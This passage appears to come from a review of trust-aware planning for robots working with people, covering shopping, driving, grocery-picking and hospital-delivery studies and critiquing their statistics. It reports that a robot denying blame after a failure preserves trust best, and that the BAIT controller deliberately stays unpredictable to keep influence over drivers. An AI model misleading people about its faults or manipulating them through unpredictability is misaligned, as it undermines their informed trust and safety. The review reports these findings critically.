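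An online planner avoids this by considering only what could follow from the present situation, and it plans again after every step. The one for the TICC-POMDP, called TICC-MCP, adapts an existing method that estimates the value of each action from thousands of random simulations. Before each move, it does the following:

1. **Guess the hidden facts.** The program draws one possibility from the robot's belief. For example, the person might want three green cups, be unable to pick up a bottle, and think the robot can pick up sweets.
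2. **Simulate the next few moves.** The program favours robot actions that did well in earlier simulations, but also tries neglected ones. It chooses the simulated person's actions in the same way, with separate scores for each possible goal. It decides at random whether each action succeeds, using the estimated abilities.
3. **Record the result.** The program adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action it tried.
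4. **Repeat until time runs out.** The robot then takes the first action with the highest average.

To make sure that it tries neglected actions, the program adds a bonus to each action's average:

c √(log N / n)

N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried this action, and c sets the size of the bonus. After 100 simulations, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07c and one tried 64 times gets 0.27c. A few unlucky early simulations therefore don't rule an action out.

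The simulated person chooses by a fixed rule and doesn't reason about the robot's plans. Without this assumption, the robot would have to plan around a person who is planning around the robot, and so on.

Joshua Lee and colleagues compared the TICC-MCP planner with a standard one that infers the person's goal but has no model of their abilities. Each robot had five rounds to learn about a simulated partner and five more for evaluation. The TICC-MCP robot scored higher on average with every number of items, shopping lists and simulations they tried. A likely reason is that when someone never picks up the bottle, a planner that ignores ability tends to conclude that it isn't on the list, even though the person may just be unable to lift it.

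### The shopping experiment

Joshua Lee and colleagues then recruited 28 people to fill a shopping list with a real robot. Only the person knew the list. The task had four kinds of item:

| | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sweets | Can pick them up | Cannot |
| Corrosive cleaner | Cannot | Can pick it up |
| Yellow cups (half are faulty) | Gets a good one 50% of the time | Gets a good one 80% of the time |
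| Green cups | Can pick them up | Can pick them up |

The person and robot each had six turns, and the lists had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone. Participants could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up. Each person played five rounds with either the TICC-MCP robot or the standard one.

Teams with the TICC-MCP robot earned significantly more in the last three rounds (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002). If the two groups were equal in size, the effect size is about 1.4, close to the table-clearing result with a real robot. People also reported more trust in the TICC-MCP robot after the final round (p = 0.037). The other three survey questions showed no significant difference, so the evidence is weaker for trust than for performance.

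The analysis leaves out four participants who said after the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaner, even though they couldn't pick it up at all. They may not have been paying attention. But the robot was supposed to correct mistaken opinions of its ability, so excluding them may have removed some of its failures from the results.

The standard robot lacked both the model of the person's abilities and the reward for calibration, so the experiment can't show whether teams did better because the robot modeled those abilities or because the person understood the robot.

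### Requirements in place of rewards

In every planner described so far, a designer has to decide how many points each result is worth. It may be easier to specify what must happen. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Pian Yu and colleagues replace the points with a requirement on a self-driving car's trip and look for the policy most likely to meet it.

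In one of the two examples, the car starts at A and must visit G, J and L in that order. The driver's trust must never fall to the lowest of seven levels. When the car reaches L, there must be at least a 50% chance that trust is at level 6 or 7.

They write this in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". The logic can refer to the robot's position and its belief about trust, and it covers requirements that a trip of finite length can satisfy. The planner then works in three stages.

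First, a program turns the requirement into a checklist a computer can follow. In this example, the checklist records whether the car has reached G, then J, then L with enough trust.

Next, the planner combines the checklist with the trust-POMDP. A situation now consists of the car's position, its belief about the driver's trust and its progress through the checklist. The car may need to take a different road from the same junction after it has visited G, even if its belief about the driver's trust is the same.

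Finally, the planner looks for the policy with the highest chance of completing the checklist. That chance is 1 once the checklist is complete. Otherwise, it is the average chance of completion across the possible outcomes of the best action. The planner keeps an upper and a lower estimate of this chance and narrows the gap between them, much as SARSOP does with rewards, until the gap at the start is no more than 0.01.

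An ordinary reward for reaching a goal wouldn't work here, because the requirement depends on the car's belief about the driver's trust. If the driver's trust were at level 6 but the car's belief assigned that level a low probability, the requirement would not be met.

The formula as printed doesn't enforce the minimum level of trust. It counts trust as too low only if the probability of the lowest level is above 100%, which can't happen. The order of the operators would also make the condition irrelevant, since "until the car eventually finishes" is already true at the start of any trip that finishes. If the program used this formula, its policies considered only the route and the trust at the end. A designer could fix the formula by requiring the probability of the lowest trust level to stay below a threshold, such as 10%, until the car actually finishes.

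The requirement also doesn't limit how far the car drives, so the car could keep driving around to raise the driver's trust. In the experiment, Pian Yu and colleagues limited this by sending the car along the shortest route if it hadn't arrived after 20 intersections.

### Testing the requirements on drivers

Pian Yu and colleagues tested the policies on 21 students in a driving simulator. For each of two requirements, every student rode the trust-aware policy's route and the shortest route. The model of trust came from data on the 100 online participants in Sheng and colleagues' earlier study of route planning.

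The planner predicted that the trust-aware policy would meet the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 73%. In the simulator, the policy met the first for 18 of the 21 drivers (86%) and the second for 17 (81%). These results are compatible with the predictions, but the sample is so small that a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 95% would fit the first result. The researchers also used the model's estimates of trust to judge whether a trip met its requirement, so the test doesn't rest entirely on what drivers reported.

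The comparison with the shortest route is less convincing. Drivers met the requirement on 85% of trips on the trust-aware routes and 77.5% of trips on the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest. Pian Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. The 21 drivers should also have made 42 trips of each kind, but the percentages don't fit that number. They would fit 40 trips of each kind, in which case the difference in meeting the requirement is three trips.

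Two of their observations raise doubts about the model of trust. Drivers who saw the car handle the same incident several times didn't necessarily come to trust it more, and those whose trust had long been low found it hard to trust the car again. A trust-POMDP doesn't record how long trust has been low, so it can't represent this difficulty.

### When should a robot ask for help?

A robot that predicts it might fail, or that its human supervisor will stop it, could hand the job over to the supervisor instead. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a revised version of *When To Seek Help*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) work out when the robot should do this.

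A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through its cameras. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the person to steer its arm. If it tries, the person can interrupt. The team earns 3 points for a success, 1 if the robot asks for help and 0 if the person interrupts, and loses 4 for a failure. Obstacles make some objects hard to reach. The robot succeeds with 75% of those and 97% of the easy ones.

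In the model, trust is a hidden state that is either high or low. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the model to data from 33 people, who each supervised 71 attempts while the robot asked for help at random. As in the hospital delivery study, they did not use participants' trust ratings to fit the model, but its trust estimates tended to rise with those ratings.

The model gives these chances that a person lets the robot carry on:

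| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy object | 100% | 97% |
| Hard object | 94% | 43% |

As with the bottles on the table, the robot learns little about trust from an easy object. Unlike the bottles, though, easy objects here don't build trust either. In the model, a success with an easy object never moves a person from low trust to high, while a success with a hard one does so 64% of the time. Starting with the easy objects would therefore not help the robot with a distrustful supervisor.

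Failing with an easy object also damages trust more, moving high trust to low 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a hard object. Asking for help with a hard object moves low trust to high 13% of the time, and Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people see the request as a sign of caution. But the 13% estimate has a reported uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

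### A threshold for asking

With two levels of trust, the belief is a single number, the probability that trust is high. Mangalindan and colleagues therefore divided it into small steps and computed the policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of every state. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. It asks for help with a hard object unless it is more than about 73% sure that trust is high.

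A robot that considered only the next object would act almost the same way. An attempt at a hard object earns 1.25 points on average if nobody interrupts. With interruptions included, the average is 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low. Asking always earns 1 point. Attempting and asking therefore have the same expected score when the probability of high trust is 0.73, which is also the planner's threshold. So planning for later trust hardly changes this policy, and the benefit should come from estimating current trust. In the table-clearing task, most of the benefit probably came from planning the order of the objects.

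The researchers tested the policy on 20 new people and analysed data from 18. Each person worked with both the trust-aware robot and one that never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007).

For a planner that ignores trust, the robot that never asked for help with hard objects was only slightly better than one that always asked. In the first experiment, people interrupted about 18% of attempts at hard objects, which made an attempt worth 1.02 points on average. If they had interrupted just over 20%, always asking would have been better. A robot that always asked would have been a useful second comparison.

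The gain is also larger than the model can explain. Each person supervised 20 easy and 20 hard objects with each robot. Based on the model's figures, the policy would average at most 79 points even if trust were always high, and the robot that never asked would average about 76. The policy should therefore have gained at most about 3 points, but the medians differed by 15. Some of this may be luck, since the robot failed at random. Supervisors may also have interrupted more often than the model predicted when working with the robot that never asked.

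### What should a robot say after a failure?

The hospital delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues adds another kind of action, the message a robot gives after it fails. When a delivery failed, the robot gave a short explanation, a longer one describing what staff were doing about the problem, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

The researchers estimated how each message affected trust:

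| Message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial preserved trust best, perhaps because the robot blamed something else, such as wrong room information. Mangalindan and colleagues recommend against using denial when the robot was at fault.

Even without denial, the best message depends on the person's trust. A short explanation works better for someone who already trusts the robot, and a long one works better for someone who doesn't. If the only goal were high trust at the next delivery, the robot should give the short explanation when it estimates more than about a 53% chance that trust is already high. A planner could include this choice, but Mangalindan and colleagues leave computing a policy and testing it on people to future work.

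The estimates are also too rough to rely on. The 16 participants made 960 decisions, and the robot failed in a quarter of the deliveries it made alone. Even if people had always let it go alone, there would have been only about 60 failures for each message, divided between two levels of trust. The difference between a 10% and a 4% chance of restoring trust could be due to one or two people.

### Drivers who learn what to expect

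A person who meets the same robot every day learns what it tends to do. If a self-driving car always gives way, commuters may stop letting it merge. Mun and colleagues designed the BAIT controller for such repeated encounters. Its hidden state is the driver's belief about the car, which runs from 0 (the car will insist on merging) to 1 (the car will give way). The belief changes slowly over many encounters, while a second hidden quantity, how the driver weighs progress against safety, can change from moment to moment.

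Trust is not part of the hidden state. It enters only as a cost on unpredictable behaviour, which the controller weighs against a cost for losing influence over the driver. Mun and colleagues' formulas and settings give these costs in three cases:

| The driver… | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| is sure the car will give way | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| has no idea what it will do | 0.05 | 0.93 |
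| is sure it will not give way | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The controller tries to keep its influence over the driver by leaving them unsure what it will do, but it also tries to be predictable so that they keep trusting it. A car that never gives way has a trust cost of only 0.10 because drivers know what to expect from it. This idea of trust is narrower than Lee and See's.

The controller estimates the driver's state with a particle filter, a large set of guesses that it reweights as evidence comes in. It keeps 20 guesses about the driver's belief and, for each one, 50 guesses about the driver's current priorities. The driver's steering and speed show which priorities are plausible. The controller also uses the distance between the cars and how fast that gap is closing, since a driver who has just seen the controller's car push in is likely to expect it to do so again.

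To choose an action, the program tries 100 random five-step sequences and predicts the driver's response to each. It effectively excludes any that risk a collision or a failed merge, then combines the rest, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Mun and colleagues tested three versions. One considers only the trust cost, one considers only the influence cost, and one switches between them. The switching version starts to favour influence when fewer than three of the last five merges succeeded or the driver seems to expect it to give way.

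### From simulated drivers to real cars

In simulation, 30 drivers each met the car in 20 successive merges. Mun and colleagues measured how far the driver advanced along the lane, where less progress meant the driver gave way more. Average progress was 1,534 with the influence version and 1,958 with the trust version, with the switching version in between. A planner built on the assumption that drivers always make the best response and never learn was no better than the trust version at getting them to give way.

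Mun and colleagues also tested a car that was predictable but assertive. The simulated drivers advanced as far as they did with the trust version (1,963), so the researchers conclude that influence depends on unpredictability. But this result follows largely from how they programmed the drivers, who became cautious when unsure how the car would behave and aggressive once they had been sure for a while, whatever that behavior was. Real drivers might well give way to a car that they know won't give way to them.

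The user study is more informative. Thirty people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and did 20 merges against each version. These are the median ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Trust version | Switching version | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers advanced further against the trust version as the merges went on, which suggests that they learned to take advantage of it. The switching version held them back significantly more than the trust version did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence version. People trusted the switching version significantly more than the influence version (p = 0.013), but their median rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale. They also felt less comfortable and more tense with it than with the trust version. The controller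 never estimates these ratings, so it can't detect when someone is losing trust in it.

Mun and colleagues ran the switching version on a small electric car, which merged in front of a second one with a human driver. The controller ran in real time, which shows that it is fast enough for a real vehicle. The driver kept giving way over ten encounters. The test included no other controller and no trust ratings.

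### Other hidden states and learned policies

Two other recent projects use parts of the same approach. One, *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026), has a structure close to that of a trust-POMDP, but the hidden state is a worker's emotional state instead of trust. This state has two components with three levels each, so the robot's belief consists of nine probabilities. The robot updates them after observing velocity, which is classed into three levels.

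*Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) keeps trust but replaces the robot with an institution that distributes services to people in a social network. A program learns the policy by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error instead of solving the model. In one version, the program is given each person's initial trust. In another, it has to learn how trust is distributed in each community from whether people accept the services. The second version is more like a trust-POMDP, since accepting a service plays the same role as letting the robot carry on.

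### What limits larger tasks

The planners that have to handle the most possibilities also depend most heavily on assumptions about people:

| Task | Hidden from the robot | When it plans | People used to fit the model | People in the test of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The goal, the person's abilities and their opinion of the robot's | Before each move | None | 24 |
| Routes with requirements | Trust (seven levels) | In advance | 100 | 21 |
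| Asking for help | Trust (two levels) | In advance | 33 | 18 |
| Hospital delivery | Trust (two levels) | No planner yet | 16 | None |
| Lane merging | The driver's belief and priorities | At each step | None reported | 30 |

Planners that compute their policies in advance still use small models. Pian Yu and colleagues' map has 36 combinations of junction and direction. With seven levels of trust, that makes 252 states, about as many as in the table-clearing task. Mangalindan and colleagues note that the computation needed to find a policy and the data needed to fit the model often limit the number of states, and that most trust models of this kind use only two levels of trust.

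Planning online makes larger tasks possible, but only by simplifying the predictions. BAIT takes about 0.11 seconds per step because it follows a single predicted course for the driver's state in each sequence, whereas a full solver would branch at every point where the driver might do something different. With this shortcut, the planner doesn't account for the benefit of learning more about the driver. A table-clearing robot that planned this way wouldn't reach for the can just to learn how much the person trusts it.

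These models also need more human data, which a faster computer can't supply. The table-clearing model has 378 separate probabilities for changes in trust, and would have 18 if it used only two levels of trust. Even a model that small can be hard to fit, because a reliable robot rarely fails. The 33 people in the help-seeking study probably saw only about 37 failures with easy objects in total, and hardly any while their trust was low. The model's estimated probability for how such a failure affects a distrustful person has an uncertainty of 0.56. Since any probability lies between 0 and 1, the data barely narrow it down.

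A new task usually needs new data, since people may react differently to a dropped glass and a late delivery. Pian Yu and colleagues avoided this by changing only the goal and keeping the same incidents as the earlier driving study, so they could reuse its model of trust. The shopping robot needs no data in advance because it assumes people update their opinions rationally, and it learns the rest as it works. Zhang and Soh's planner gets its predictions from a language model instead.

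Learned policies have the same difficulty. The program in *Do You Trust the Process?* can learn how much people trust the institution, but it needs a rule for how their trust changes. Someone would still have to find that rule for a robot by watching people work with it.
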